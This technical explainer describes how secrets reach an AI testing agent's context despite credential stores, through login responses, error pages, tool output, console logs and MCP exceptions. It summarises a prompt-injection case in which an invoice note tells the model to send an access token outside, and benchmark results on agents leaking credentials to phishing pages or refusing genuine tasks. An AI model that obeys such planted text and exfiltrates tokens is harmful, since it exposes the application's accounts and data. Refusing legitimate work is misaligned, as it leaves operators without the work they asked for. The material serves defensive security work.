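# How secrets reach the model around a credential store in agent-driven testing: responses, tool output, screenshots and downloaded files

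## What a credential store protects during an agent-run test

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Software teams now use agents to test web applications and APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Some tests look for everyday faults, such as a form that loses what the user typed, and others for security holes. Much of a typical application sits behind a login page, so the agent needs an account with a password.

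A credential store, or vault, is software that holds passwords and keys and supplies them when an action needs them. It lets the agent log in without the model receiving the password. But in a typical test, the application also creates other secrets, displays them on its pages and writes them into files, and those never pass through the store.

### The agent loop

Suppose an agent tests an invoicing application. The team has set up a staging copy for it, a private duplicate that real customers never use. The ordinary software around the model is the harness: it runs the model's tools, holds the history of the run and determines what the model receives. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a testing agent goes through the same steps:

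1. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task, for instance to check that an accountant can cancel an invoice.
2. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "open the login page".
3. If the model has returned a tool call, the harness runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model.
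5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a final message.

The credential store supplies the password in step 3, after the model has asked for a login and while ordinary software is carrying it out. In step 4, a simple harness passes whatever that action produced back to the model without inspecting it.

The model context is everything the harness sends for the model's next step, including earlier tool results and images. Bolin explains that each new prompt in Codex contains the whole of the previous one. If the tenth tool call in a run of sixty returns a password, the harness therefore sends that password to the model about fifty times. When a long run outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. That version may still contain the password, so operators can't count on this step to remove it.

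### Two ways to supply a secret

Auth0's *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, a developer guide from a company that sells login services, says credential stores for agents follow the principle that the model decides what to do and only ordinary code touches the credentials. Two designs apply this principle, one suited to login forms and the other to API requests.

In the form design, the model works with a placeholder. Browser Use's *Sensitive Data* documents this design for an open-source library that lets a model operate a browser. The operator gives the library a list that pairs a name such as `x_pass` with the real password, and the login task refers to the password by that name. After the model outputs a request to type `x_pass` into the password field, the library enters the real password instead. The library also filters the listed values out of the text it sends to the model.

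The command-line tool agent-browser gives the model a smaller role in logging in. According to agent-browser's *Security*, the model only names a saved login, and the program finds the form, fills it in and submits it. Before logging in on a page that is already open, the program checks that the page's scheme (`http` or `https`), host name and port all match the saved address, so a look-alike site does not get the password.

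API tests usually have no form to fill in. Instead, a program proves its identity by attaching a key to each request, normally in a header, one of the labelled lines sent before the request's content. The usual design here is a proxy, a program that relays the agent's network traffic and adds the key on the way out. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a simple version in its security architecture for healthcare AI agents. The agent's container holds no keys. The agent sends its request to a companion process on the same machine, which inserts the key, forwards the request and returns the response. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

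Commercial products differ mainly in where the proxy sits and what stands in for the key:

- Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the operator's own machine. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and finds only the dummy value `proxy-managed` where the key would be. The proxy overwrites the relevant header as the request leaves.
- Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a placeholder in the sandbox and a vault outside it. The real key joins the request at the network boundary, and only if the request is going to a domain that the operator has allowed.
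- Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* covers custom tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. A dedicated proxy fetches the credential from the vault, so even the harness never receives it.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that a proxy keeps the stored key out of the agent's reach. The researchers ran 16 checks from inside a system with such a proxy, and all passed. They found no credential in the sandbox's settings, twelve common file locations or the agent's own outgoing request. A request to GitHub still succeeded, so the proxy had logged in on the agent's behalf. They also called three echo services, websites that repeat back whatever request they receive, and none had received the key.

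Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, whose own vault they were testing, and they describe their sample as small and hand-picked. More importantly for agent-run tests, they checked whether code in the sandbox could find the stored key or send it to the wrong place, but did not test browser tools or whether an agent could capture the new tokens that an application issues when an old one expires.

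### What comes back from the application

Both designs control which application receives a stored secret and keep the model out of that exchange, but they don't control what the application sends back. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for one of these proxies, states that the proxy guarantees a secret goes only to a host the operator chose for it, but "does not stop that host from sending the secret back".

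Varlock searches responses and turns returning secrets back into placeholders, but it treats this as an extra layer, not a guarantee. The search matches only exact copies and skips responses that are compressed or larger than two megabytes. It covers only the values that the proxy itself sends to the responding host. If the application creates a new secret, the proxy has no copy to search for, so the secret passes through.

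OpenAI's *Shell* describes a tool that runs commands in a hosted container. The model works with a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate process substitutes the secret's value in requests to approved domains. The sample code sends a dummy secret to httpbin.org, one of the echo services in the Corvic test, and asks the model to report what it sees. OpenAI states that raw secrets do not appear in the model context, but the page doesn't describe a filter that would remove them from responses. Operators who plan to rely on the feature can run the example to check whether the dummy secret reaches the model.

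Once a form is filled, the password is in the page and can reach the model from there. A screenshot can capture it if the field does not mask its contents, so Browser Use advises operators to switch off the model's image input. With agent-browser, the model can also request the page's text, its underlying code and the browser's console messages. The tool's output controls are off by default, and they only mark where page content begins and ends or cut it to a maximum length, without removing secrets.

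### Three kinds of secret in one test

In the invoicing test, the store holds the test account's password and the seed for its one-time codes. An authenticator app uses the seed to calculate the short numbers that a user types after the password. The agent encounters five other secrets during the run.

| Secret | Where the run meets it | Kind | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Credential store | Provided | Log in, together with a one-time code |
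| Seed for one-time codes | Credential store | Provided | Calculate valid codes |
| Access token | Login response | Issued | Act as the logged-in user until it expires |
| Refresh token | Login response | Issued | Obtain new access tokens |
| Database connection string | Error page | Discovered | Open the database, if the network allows it |
| API key | Settings page | Discovered | Send API requests as the key's owner |
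| Webhook signing secret | Downloaded configuration export | Discovered | Forge notices that seem to come from the application |

A provided secret is one that the operator gives the system before the test. An issued secret is one that the application creates during the test, usually an access token, which is a string that proves to the application that its bearer has logged in. A discovered secret is one that the agent comes across although nobody gave it to the system. For example, a poorly written error page may print the full connection string, a single line containing the database's address, user name and password. Webhooks are automatic notices from one system to another, such as "invoice 1042 is paid", and the receiver uses the signing secret to check that a notice is genuine.

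This distinction determines how software can catch the secret. For a provided secret, the harness can search all incoming text for the exact value. An issued secret's value isn't known in advance, but when and where it will appear is roughly predictable, since a login response normally has a labelled field for the access token. For a discovered secret, neither the value nor the location is known in advance.

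Belt's *Credential-Blind Agentic Pentesting* argues that discovered secrets are the main problem in penetration testing, where testers attack a system with its owner's permission. In one of Belt's trials, the working credential was the cracked password `s3rvice`, which is short and looks much like an ordinary word. Patterns written to recognise secrets missed it. Belt's remedy is to replace each secret with a reference, a stand-in name that the harness can later turn back into the secret.

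These labels describe where a secret comes from, but a provided secret can still return by one of the other routes. When Belt ran a network tool against a live practice machine, the tool printed the password it had just used. A secret's label also depends on what the agent does. If the agent presses a button that creates a new API key, the key on the settings page is issued rather than discovered.

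A credential store can fully protect the password and one-time code used to obtain an access token, while the login response still gives the model that token and a refresh token. Anyone who reads the access token in the model context can skip the password and code until the token expires, and the refresh token can extend that period.

Stores can protect issued tokens when the login runs through them. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a vault that renews access tokens on the user's behalf, and for some agents Docker's proxy runs the whole sign-in outside the sandbox. But Docker warns that signing in inside the sandbox leaves the real token there. This is awkward for testing because the team often wants to test the login page too, and an agent can find that page's faults only by going through it.

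### Who can read the model context

Once a secret is in the model context, the model provider receives it, unless the operator runs the model on its own machines. Belt treats the provider as the main party to guard against. Even a provider acting in good faith may log prompts, keep them for a period that depends on its terms, or have to produce them in a lawsuit. A break-in at the provider could also expose them to outsiders.

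The operator's own records matter just as much, because a secret can remain in them long after it has dropped out of the prompt. The harness normally writes a transcript so that people can review the run or resume it after a crash. Anthropic, for example, keeps a permanent log of each session outside the model context, and the harness can fetch earlier events from it. Kenney and colleagues also list memory stores, error messages and code written by the model as places where copies collect. If a team attaches transcripts to its bug reports, everyone with access to the bug tracker can read any access token in them, including people who have no account on the application.

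Some systems divide a test among several agents, and when one agent passes its history to another, any secrets in that history are included. Outside tool servers receive whatever the model writes into a tool call, plus any results that pass through them.

A stranger can also try to obtain a secret by planting instructions in a page, an attack called prompt injection. In the invoicing application, a customer might be able to write an invoice note instructing the model to send the current access token to an outside address. The model would receive that text alongside the operator's real instructions. Models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data, as Auth0 points out, and a rule such as "never reveal this token" does not reliably prevent the leak. Kenney and colleagues cite a study that tested ten defences against prompt injection and found none of them robust. Keeping the secret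 out of the model's context avoids the problem because the model then has no secret to send.

The harm from an exposed secret depends on what it gives access to. An attacker could do little with an access token that expires after an hour and only opens a staging copy of invented invoices. A connection string is more dangerous if the staging database contains real customer records or if the same password works on the live system.

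### CredLeakBench: how often agents send secrets to the wrong place

An attacker can make an agent disclose a secret through prompt injection or, more simply, by asking for it on a convincing page. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such phishing works. It gave agents made-up passwords and personal details for 15 invented services, including banks, shops and health providers, then presented them with phishing pages, which imitate a real service to collect logins. Each page carried one of eight warning signs, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address or an unencrypted connection. Every phishing case had a genuine counterpart, so an agent could not do well simply by refusing to act.

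In the directed setting, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to log in. In the autonomous setting, the agent had all the account details and was told to sort an inbox, but nobody asked it to log in anywhere. The researchers counted a leak only when the agent submitted account information to an unauthorised address, regardless of what it wrote about its own behaviour. They tested seven models, with three runs each.

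| Model | Leak rate, directed | Leak rate, autonomous | Genuine tasks left undone, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | about 41.4% | about 45.3% |

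(The autonomous figures for Llama are averages over the four styles of user request that the researchers tried.)

Every model leaked in both settings. Leak rates were low in the autonomous setting, but much of the improvement came from inaction. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of phishing cases but left 88.3% of the genuine tasks undone. Instructions made a large difference. GPT-5-mini's directed leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4% when the researchers gave it the official domain and told it to compare addresses. The directed rates in the table are averages over runs with and without these instructions.

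A good share of the leaks involved one warning sign, an unencrypted connection to the correct host name. Each of the seven models leaked in 81% to 94% of directed cases of this kind. It is debatable whether these cases belong with the other failures, because the address is the right organisation's, but anyone on the network path could read the password. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5's leak rate in directed cases would be about 10%.

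Ahmed and colleagues also tried a third setting, in which the phishing message concerned a real need, such as an unpaid bill, and the agent could find the genuine address elsewhere. The best model reached the genuine site without leaking in only 27.7% of cases.

The benchmark gives the agent the account details at the outset and counts only disclosure to a deceptive destination, so these numbers don't measure whether a credential store keeps secrets out of the model's context. In the invoicing test, a model could receive all five additional secrets, submit none of them to such a destination and have a leak rate of zero, even though the provider and the stored transcript both had copies.

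The results support using a store for provided secrets, because a store can check the destination in code without depending on the model's judgement. Varlock never adds a secret to an unencrypted request, and agent-browser's comparison of addresses would reject the same page. Neither check applies to an access token the model has already read in a login response, because the model can write the token into a request itself.

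## Secrets in application responses and error pages

A web application answers each request with an HTTP response, which has a status code (200 for success, 500 for a server error), headers, and a body that contains the page or data. The credential store protects only the request, so a secret in any part of the response can still reach the model.

### One login at the level of HTTP

The invoicing test begins when the model initiates a login as the test accountant. The harness prepares a request with the account's email address and a placeholder, and the store swaps the placeholder for the password as the request leaves. Login requests normally carry the password in the body, which some stores can't rewrite. Anthropic's service for hosted agents can make the swap in a request's headers or body. Docker's custom secrets work only in headers, and the open-source tool described in fnox's *Credential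 proxy* fills in only one header or one URL parameter.

The application checks the password and replies. All values in this mock response are invented:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Cache-Control: no-store
Set-Cookie: session=mock-c71ab9; HttpOnly; Secure   <-- SECRET: session cookie

{
  "access_token": "mock-a4e7d02",                   <-- SECRET: access token
  "token_type": "Bearer",
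  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "mock-rb81a55",                  <-- SECRET: refresh token
  "user": {"id": 17, "role": "accountant"}
}
```

The `Set-Cookie` header tells the browser to store a session cookie and send it with later requests, which keeps the user logged in. Programs that call the API send the access token instead, and some applications issue both. A simple harness appends the response body to the model context, so the model receives the two tokens. If the tool also reports headers, the model receives the cookie as well.

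A filter that searches only for the stored password misses all three values because the application has just created them, and the filter's log would show no secrets exposed during the login.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) sets a stricter goal for its broker, a program that uses secrets on an agent's behalf. The agent must never obtain the secret or anything that works equally well, such as a reusable session token. This login does not meet that goal, even though the password stayed hidden.

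The token fields follow the format in the IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), the current draft of a widely used standard for granting access. The draft requires `Cache-Control: no-store` on any response that contains tokens or other sensitive information. The header forbids web caches to keep a copy, but a harness can still write the body to a transcript. A harness could withhold any body sent with this header, although many applications also send it with harmless pages.

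Some applications send the user to a separate login service, which returns the browser to the application with an authorization code in the address. Any tool that reports the current address or the redirect's `Location` header passes that code to the model. The code is less dangerous than a token. The OAuth draft recommends that it expire within ten minutes, allows it to be exchanged for a token only once, and normally ties it to a second secret kept by the program that started the login.

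### Letting the harness keep the session

The most direct remedy is for the harness to log in itself. It sends the login request, stores the cookie and tokens where the model cannot read them, and returns only the name of the open session, `accountant`. When the model requests invoice 1042 in that session, the harness attaches the right credential. It also uses the refresh token when the access token expires. Permission tests still work, because the harness can open a second session for a read-only user and the model can attempt the same cancellation in both.

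When an agent in a Docker sandbox signs in to an outside service, Docker's proxy replaces the tokens in the login response with dummy values, unless the sandbox's configuration sets `passthrough: true`. For sign-ins that users configure themselves, the service must return the refresh token in a field called exactly `refresh_token`, so an in-house application that calls the field `refreshToken` would need its own handling.

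This prevents the model from testing the login. It can't check whether the cookie has the `HttpOnly` setting, which stops scripts in the page from reading it. It also can't check whether logging out ends the session, or whether the application accepts an altered token. A harness can restore much of this ability with special operations. One might report a cookie's settings without its value, and another might resend an old token after logout and return only the status code. But someone has to write each operation, so the agent can't improvise a test that nobody foresaw.

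This arrangement also covers only logins that the harness performs. If the agent registers a new user and the application logs that user in straight away, the new tokens arrive in an ordinary response.

### Credentials that the application repeats

A key that a proxy has added to a request can come back in the reply. Docker gives the example of an error message that repeats the request's headers. A registration page that rejects an email address may also send the form back with the submitted password still filled in.

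Designers of credential brokers can overlook credentials that come back in responses. Kenneth Hartman's IETF draft *CB4A* (2026) lists eleven threats to such a broker, including stolen tokens and attempts to bypass it, but does not list this one.

The Corvic test doesn't cover this path either, because its echo services never received the key and so had nothing to repeat. Kenney and colleagues estimate that a vault lowers the risk of leaks through logs and errors from 16 to 8 on a scale up to 25. They present these scores as expert judgement, not measurement.

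Several proxies search responses for the credentials they have added. They differ in which encodings they recognise, meaning standard ways of rewriting text so that it fits into an address or a data file:

- Docker recognises a custom secret in its original form and in three encodings: JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and base64. It doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which an application uses for live updates, and it can miss a secret that the application splits across several fields.
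- Permit's *Security* describes a commercial proxy that recognises the original, two kinds of base64 and lowercase hexadecimal. It looks for the percent-encoded form only if it sent the secret in the address. A change of letter case or certain JSON escapes will defeat it.
- fnox swaps a repeated secret back to its placeholder. For secrets sent in the address, it recognises both the original and the percent-encoded form.

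None of the three includes HTML escaping, which turns `&` into `&amp;`. If a page repeats the password `rain&7bow` in this form, a search for exact copies misses it. Operators can avoid the problem by giving the test account a long random password made only of letters and digits, which JSON, percent and HTML escaping normally leave unchanged.

These searches also work only if the proxy can read the traffic. Permit's proxy passes encrypted connections through unread by default, and in that mode it neither adds credentials nor searches for them. Operators can also turn off the search for a single credential. Permit's *Credentials & Connections* warns that, with the search off, "the agent receives the secret whenever the upstream echoes it."

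Varlock's proxy skips compressed responses, Docker's returns a 502 error if it can't decode one, and Permit's withholds them all. Blocking is safer, but in a test it can produce a false finding, because the agent sees a failure that the application didn't cause. WorkOS, which sells login services, deals with this by marking every response with a header that shows whether the request reached the real service. A testing harness needs a similar label so that the agent doesn't report the proxy's errors as bugs.

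### Keys, links and other people's records

Applications also return secrets that no request contained. A page's scripts may include keys for outside services. Some of these are meant to be public, such as a map key that works only on one website. Others are private server keys that a developer put in the wrong file. The browser doesn't display these keys, but a tool that fetches the page's source returns them.

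Links can be secrets too. Anyone with a password reset link can choose a new password for the account, and anyone with a signed download URL can fetch the file until the URL expires. The signed URL may be in a field with an ordinary name such as `invoice_pdf`, so a filter that looks for suspicious field names will miss it.

Kenney and colleagues recommend removing signed URLs and secrets in query strings from logs, and a harness can apply the same rule to responses. The signature in a signed URL is usually in the query string, the part of the address after the question mark. But the query string also holds page numbers and search terms, which an agent needs to test a search page. The harness can keep the parameter names and hide their values, except for parameters the operator has listed as safe. Reset links need a separate rule if the application puts the secret in the path, as in `/reset/mock-8fk2`.

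An application may also return too much data about other users. MITRE's *CWE-522*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, cites a messaging platform that sent out every field in its user and group records. In the invoicing application, a page might show only colleagues' names while the API response behind it includes each person's API key.

Ridge Security's *Your Pentest Agent Needs the Credential. Its LLM Doesn’t* (2026) describes such a case. An agent logs in and calls an account API, which unexpectedly returns another user's email address and access token. The agent's next step is to test whether that token gives access to an administrative API. In a typical system, the model receives the actual email address and token. Ridge Security, which sells a testing platform, argues that the model needs to be told only that the response contained an email address and a token, and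 that it can then use the token through a reference.

### Cutting a response down before the model reads it

The harness can reduce a response in several ways, and each removes something that a tester might want.

The simplest defense is to strip headers that carry credentials. PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages*, a page from a company that sells filtering software, lists `Authorization`, `Cookie`, `Set-Cookie` and `X-Api-Key`. WorkOS's proxy removes cookies from both requests and responses. An application that relies on cookies would then treat every request as coming from a new visitor, so a testing harness has to keep the cookies and reattach them. Applications can also invent their own header names, so a short list of permitted headers is safer than a list of forbidden ones. In the mock login, stripping headers removes the session cookie but leaves both tokens in the body.

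The harness can filter the response body so that only named JSON fields reach the model. An allowlist for the login response might contain `token_type`, `expires_in` and `user.role`, which would keep out both tokens. A list of forbidden fields is easier to write but fails when the application uses `accessToken` where the list has `access_token`. The allowlist needs to be kept up to date for every type of response, and a permitted field that holds free text, such as an invoice note, can still contain a secret. A more serious problem for security testing is that if the application starts returning users' API keys by mistake, the allowlist hides the field that the agent should report.

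The harness can avoid this by describing the body instead of sending it. It reports the status, the structure and the type of each field, and adds values only for fields on the allowlist. For a request that lists users, the model might receive this:

```
status: 200
body: list of 12 records, each with
  id:             integer
  name:           text
  role:           "accountant" (9 records), "viewer" (3 records)
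  password_hash:  text
  api_key:        text or empty
```

A description of a response's structure, including its field names, is enough for the model to report that the application exposes password hashes (the scrambled forms in which applications store passwords) and API keys, without seeing their values. But the description will contain secrets if the application uses them as field names, for example by listing active sessions under their tokens. The harness should replace any field name that it doesn't recognise from the application's documentation.

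Descriptions work less well for everyday faults, because these are often in the values. The model can't detect a wrong invoice total or a page showing the wrong customer from field types. The operator can put such fields on the allowlist, or the harness can compare the values itself and report the result, such as that the total doesn't equal the sum of the lines. The harness should not offer free-form comparisons on secret fields, because a model that can test whether a token starts with "a" can work out the rest one character at a time.

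These controls have to cover every route by which a response can reach the model. If the agent sends requests only through the harness's HTTP tool, the harness can apply them there. But an agent that can also write and run its own scripts can use one to fetch the same address and print the whole response. The operator then has to filter the script's output, or the response itself in a proxy that reads the decrypted traffic.

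### Error pages and stack traces

When an application fails, it may return a page meant for its developers. The page often includes a stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the failure occurred. In debug mode, a setting for use during development, some applications add the request and their own configuration. Suppose the agent searches for an invoice number that contains a stray quotation mark:

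```
HTTP/1.1 500 Internal Server Error
Content-Type: text/plain

OperationalError: query failed on
postgres://invoices:mock-db-pw@db.internal/main     <-- SECRET: database password
  File "/srv/app/search.py", line 88, in find_invoices

Request headers
  Authorization: Bearer mock-a4e7d02                <-- SECRET: access token, repeated

Settings
  WEBHOOK_SIGNING_SECRET = mock-wh-51c0             <-- SECRET: signing secret
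```

On this page, the application repeats the access token that the harness had withheld from the model. The token is in the body, so stripping headers has no effect, and field lists don't help because the page is plain text. Exceptions raised by the agent's own tools reach the model in much the same way, because agent frameworks feed printed output into the model context (Zhang, 2026, *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*).

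Ordinary users seldom see such error pages, because they mostly enter what the developers expected. A tester deliberately leaves out required fields, sends text where a number belongs and tries characters that have a special meaning to the database. The product described in Escape's *AI App Pentesting FAQ* is expected to send attack inputs to the application. A second agent then repeats every suspected finding against the live application before reporting it. If an error page reveals a flaw, the application therefore returns that page at least twice, and the product records the HTTP traffic as evidence.

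As of April 2026, PolicyLayer had found no named public case in which an agent got a live API key from a tool's stack trace and the key then leaked into a public transcript. The case for acting rests on the known behavior of error messages and the number of errors a test provokes.

The usual control is to switch off debug mode in the staging copy. The application then returns a short message with an error number and writes the details to its own log for developers. However, the agent loses the file name and line number, which help it explain a bug or propose a fix. As a compromise, the harness can pass on the type of error and its location in the code but drop the message, the request and the settings. It must recognise the error page's format to do this, and it should withhold the whole page when it doesn't.

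Sometimes the team wants to test for debug pages, because a live system that shows one to strangers has a serious flaw. The staging copy should then run with the live system's settings, so that any debug page that appears is a real finding. The harness can report the page's address and type and the names of the exposed settings, without their values.

Security testers also need error pages as proof. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes that no finding enter a report without a receipt, such as a raw HTTP response or an error that shows whether an attack worked. NeuroSploit, the harness dos Santos built, runs 27 fixed checks on the evidence before any model votes on a finding.

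Those checks are meant to stop false findings, but the same arrangement could protect secrets. The harness would store the full error page, run the check on it locally and give the model only the verdict. A person could read the page when the check returns "needs review" or when no check covers the weakness. The checks already run, but dos Santos leaves measuring their accuracy to later work. The stored pages would also need as much protection as the credential store, since they contain the same kinds of secret.

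No filter will recognise every error page, so the staging copy should have its own database password, API keys and signing secrets, none of which work on the live system.

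## Secrets in tool output, logs and exceptions

The agent's own tools can also expose secrets to the model. A command-line program prints its results to standard output and usually prints warnings and errors to standard error. In an agent-run test, the harness commonly captures this text and adds it to the model's context, so a line that a developer wrote for debugging can put a password in the model's next prompt. Programmers could long assume that the reader was the person at the terminal who had typed the password, so showing it again did little harm.

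Suppose the agent in the invoicing test runs a helper script that creates a sample invoice. The script's author once added a line to find out why a login failed and never took it out. The harness runs the script and appends everything it prints:

```
session: {'user': 'accountant', 'token': 'mock-a4e7d02'}   <-- SECRET: access token
Invoice 1043 created
```

The script has done its job and the test continues, so nobody has a reason to look at the first line.

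Log files normally reach the model when the agent opens them, typically after a test has failed, because a harness doesn't usually send them. Passwords were getting into browser-test logs even when no agent was involved. Bodenstein's *Don't leak secrets in E2E webdriverio debug logs*, a ticket for MongoDB's Compass program, reports that the team's logs recorded every parameter of every browser command, including the password when a test filled in a password field.

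### Where tools print secrets

All values in these mock lines are invented.

| Source | Mock output |
|---|---|
| Command that repeats its arguments | `+ login --user acct --password mock-pw-93` |
| Verbose HTTP output | `> Authorization: Bearer mock-a4e7d02` |
| Environment or configuration dump | `DATABASE_URL=postgres://invoices:mock-db-pw@db.internal/main` |
| Browser console | `[info] session renewed, token=mock-a4e7d02` |
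| Network listing | `GET /files/1042.pdf?signature=mock-9d1e 200` |
| Confirmation of an action | `Header set: Authorization: Bearer mock-a4e7d02` |
| Exception that prints the rejected input | `Extra inputs are not permitted [input_value='mock-pw-93']` |

The "Header set" line is based on a real case. fredluz, in *[Security] Sensitive values leaked into stdout and model transcripts*, examined Browse, a browser tool designed for language-model agents. Four of its commands repeated the typed text, cookies, request headers and browser storage values they were given. A fifth listed the forms on a page, including the contents of filled-in password fields, which the browser would have shown on screen as dots.

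Whether such an echo is harmful depends on where the credential store substitutes the real secret for its placeholder. If the tool itself makes the swap before typing a password, a confirmation that repeats the typed text can return the real password. If a proxy adds the key at the network boundary, the tool has only the placeholder to repeat. Verbose HTTP output behind a proxy also shows only the placeholder in the outgoing request, but it still shows the application's new session cookie in the reply.

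A tool can print its environment variables without anyone asking for them. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to supply keys. Playwriter, a tool with which agents run browser code, used to print the result of each expression automatically. The ordinary instruction to open a page returns an object describing the server's response. Playwriter printed that object four levels deep, which included every environment variable of its own process, among them API keys and tokens. Since version 0.0.103, released in spring 2026, it prints nothing for such objects unless the agent asks for specific fields.

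A page's scripts write messages for developers to the browser console, so its contents depend on the application's programmers. Agents have good reason to read it, and *Console & Eval*, a guide to Microsoft's browser-control software Playwright, recommends checking it for errors when a page is broken. The guide's sample output includes the address of a failed request, which in the invoicing application could be a signed download link.

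### What 17,022 agent skills printed

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured this problem on a large scale in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, their 2026 study of agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions, usually with scripts, that gives an agent an additional ability, such as searching a mailbox. The researchers copied the catalogue of SkillsMP, a public marketplace, on 12 February 2026. From its 170,226 skills they drew a random sample of 17,022 and narrowed it down in three steps:

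1. **Static analysis, without running anything.** The researchers searched the instructions and code for terms connected with credentials. In the code, they kept cases in which a credential went to a function that prints, writes a file or sends data over the network. In the instructions, they looked for sentences about handling credentials and for signs of manipulation. This left 3,156 skills.
2. **Sandbox runs.** They ran each remaining skill with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated container stocked with mock credentials. Each credential carried a marker unique to that skill, so that they could trace any leak. Every skill had three ordinary runs and three in which the content it processed contained a malicious instruction. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one attacked run, and 1,427 did.
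3. **Review by hand.** Three researchers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They judged 907 harmless, because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of the job. They classed 437 as vulnerable through carelessness and 83 as malicious.

The 520 affected skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues. The careless skills accounted for 1,371 of these, and the researchers attribute 1,007 of the 1,371 (73.5%) to printing or console logging. The share falls to 59% across all 1,708 issues because the malicious skills mostly used other methods. Besides forgotten print statements, the category includes other debug output and API responses.

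One skill for Google's office software printed an access token and a refresh token in its normal output.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leak credentials through at least one channel during normal execution. Yet 237 of the 437 careless skills showed a leak in at most one of their three ordinary runs and qualified because of the attacked runs. An operator who runs a tool once and finds no secret in its output therefore has only weak evidence that the tool is safe.

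The study counted flaws in marketplace skills, not secrets that reached a model during a run, so the 3.1% doesn't estimate how often an agent-run test leaks a secret. Many of these skills are personal scripts that their authors published without cleaning them up. A company's testing tools may get more review, but they also log in more often and provoke more errors. The study also placed mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and arguments. A proxy-based store would have put dummy values in many of those places, and printing a dummy value does no harm. However, the study probably missed some leaks, because its code analysis followed credentials only within single functions, and only in Python and JavaScript.

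In testing, too, a harness that captures standard output will capture any token a script prints, whether the script came from a marketplace or from the company's own developers.

### Playwright MCP and the console-log gap

Playwright MCP connects models to a browser through the Model Context Protocol. The operator can write names and secret values into a file and start the server with the `--secrets` option. According to Playwright's *Configuration*, the server then handles these values much as Browser Use's library does, entering the real value when the model types its name and redacting the value wherever a tool response contains it as plain text. If the invoicing application repeats the test password in an error message, the model should not see it in the response.

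Until the end of June 2026, this protection did not cover saved console logs, so if a script on the page wrote the password to the browser console, the saved log still contained it. Microsoft lists the fix in the release notes for Playwright MCP 0.0.77 as "Redact secrets in console log artifacts". In the notes for Playwright CLI 0.1.15, the command-line version, Microsoft states that configured secret values are now redacted in captured console logs. Both entries refer to the same code change.

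It is less clear how directly the old logs reached the model. "Artifacts" are normally files that a run leaves behind, and the model would see one only if the agent opened it. Bug0's *Playwright MCP and CLI now redact secrets from console logs*, a blog post from a company that sells browser testing, describes a more direct leak. According to the post, the tool that returns console messages to the model also did not redact secrets. Microsoft's notes neither confirm nor rule this out. An operator can check an installed version by putting a dummy value in the secrets file, having a page log it, and looking for it in both the tool's reply and the saved file.

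The model may receive console messages without asking for them. According to Playwright's notes for version 0.0.51, that release added a setting that controls which console messages the server includes in its replies. The default was `info`, which also lets through routine messages. Operators can raise the threshold to `error` to reduce the volume, but an error message can also contain a token.

The June fix covers only values in the secrets file, so a page that logs a newly issued access token still exposes it. The fix also matches only plain text, so it can miss a password that the page has encoded or split across two messages, as Bug0 points out. Playwright's documentation describes the whole feature as "a convenience, not a security boundary".

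In the same release, the server also began omitting the contents of `data:` addresses, which hold an entire file within the address, from its page snapshots and network output. The stated purpose was to stop these long strings from flooding the output, but the change also helps, apparently by accident, to keep out encoded secrets that a plain-text filter could miss.

### Exceptions and rejected arguments

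An exception is a program's signal that something has gone wrong, and its message often quotes the value that caused the problem.

In systems built on the Model Context Protocol, error text reaches the model by design. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, recommends that the client (here, the harness) pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. A proposal by fredericbarthelet (2025), since adopted, treats rejected arguments as tool execution errors too. This is useful in a test, for example when the model has sent a date in the wrong format. The specification also requires servers to sanitize tool outputs but does not prescribe a method.

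The protocol's two main software kits for building tool servers handle unexpected exceptions differently. A tool looking up an invoice might fail to reach the database and raise an exception whose message contains the connection string.

- **Python, version 2.** The model learns only that the named tool failed. Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors* explains that the exception's text may describe the server's internals, so the kit writes it to the server's log and keeps it out of the reply.
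- **TypeScript, version 2.** According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the exception's message becomes the text of the result, so the model receives the connection string.

The Python protection depends on the installed version. A plain installation now provides the 2.x line (Real Python, 2026). However, Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* states that the 1.x line still receives security patches and advises developers to stay on 1.x until they have converted their code. An operator therefore has to check which version each tool server runs.

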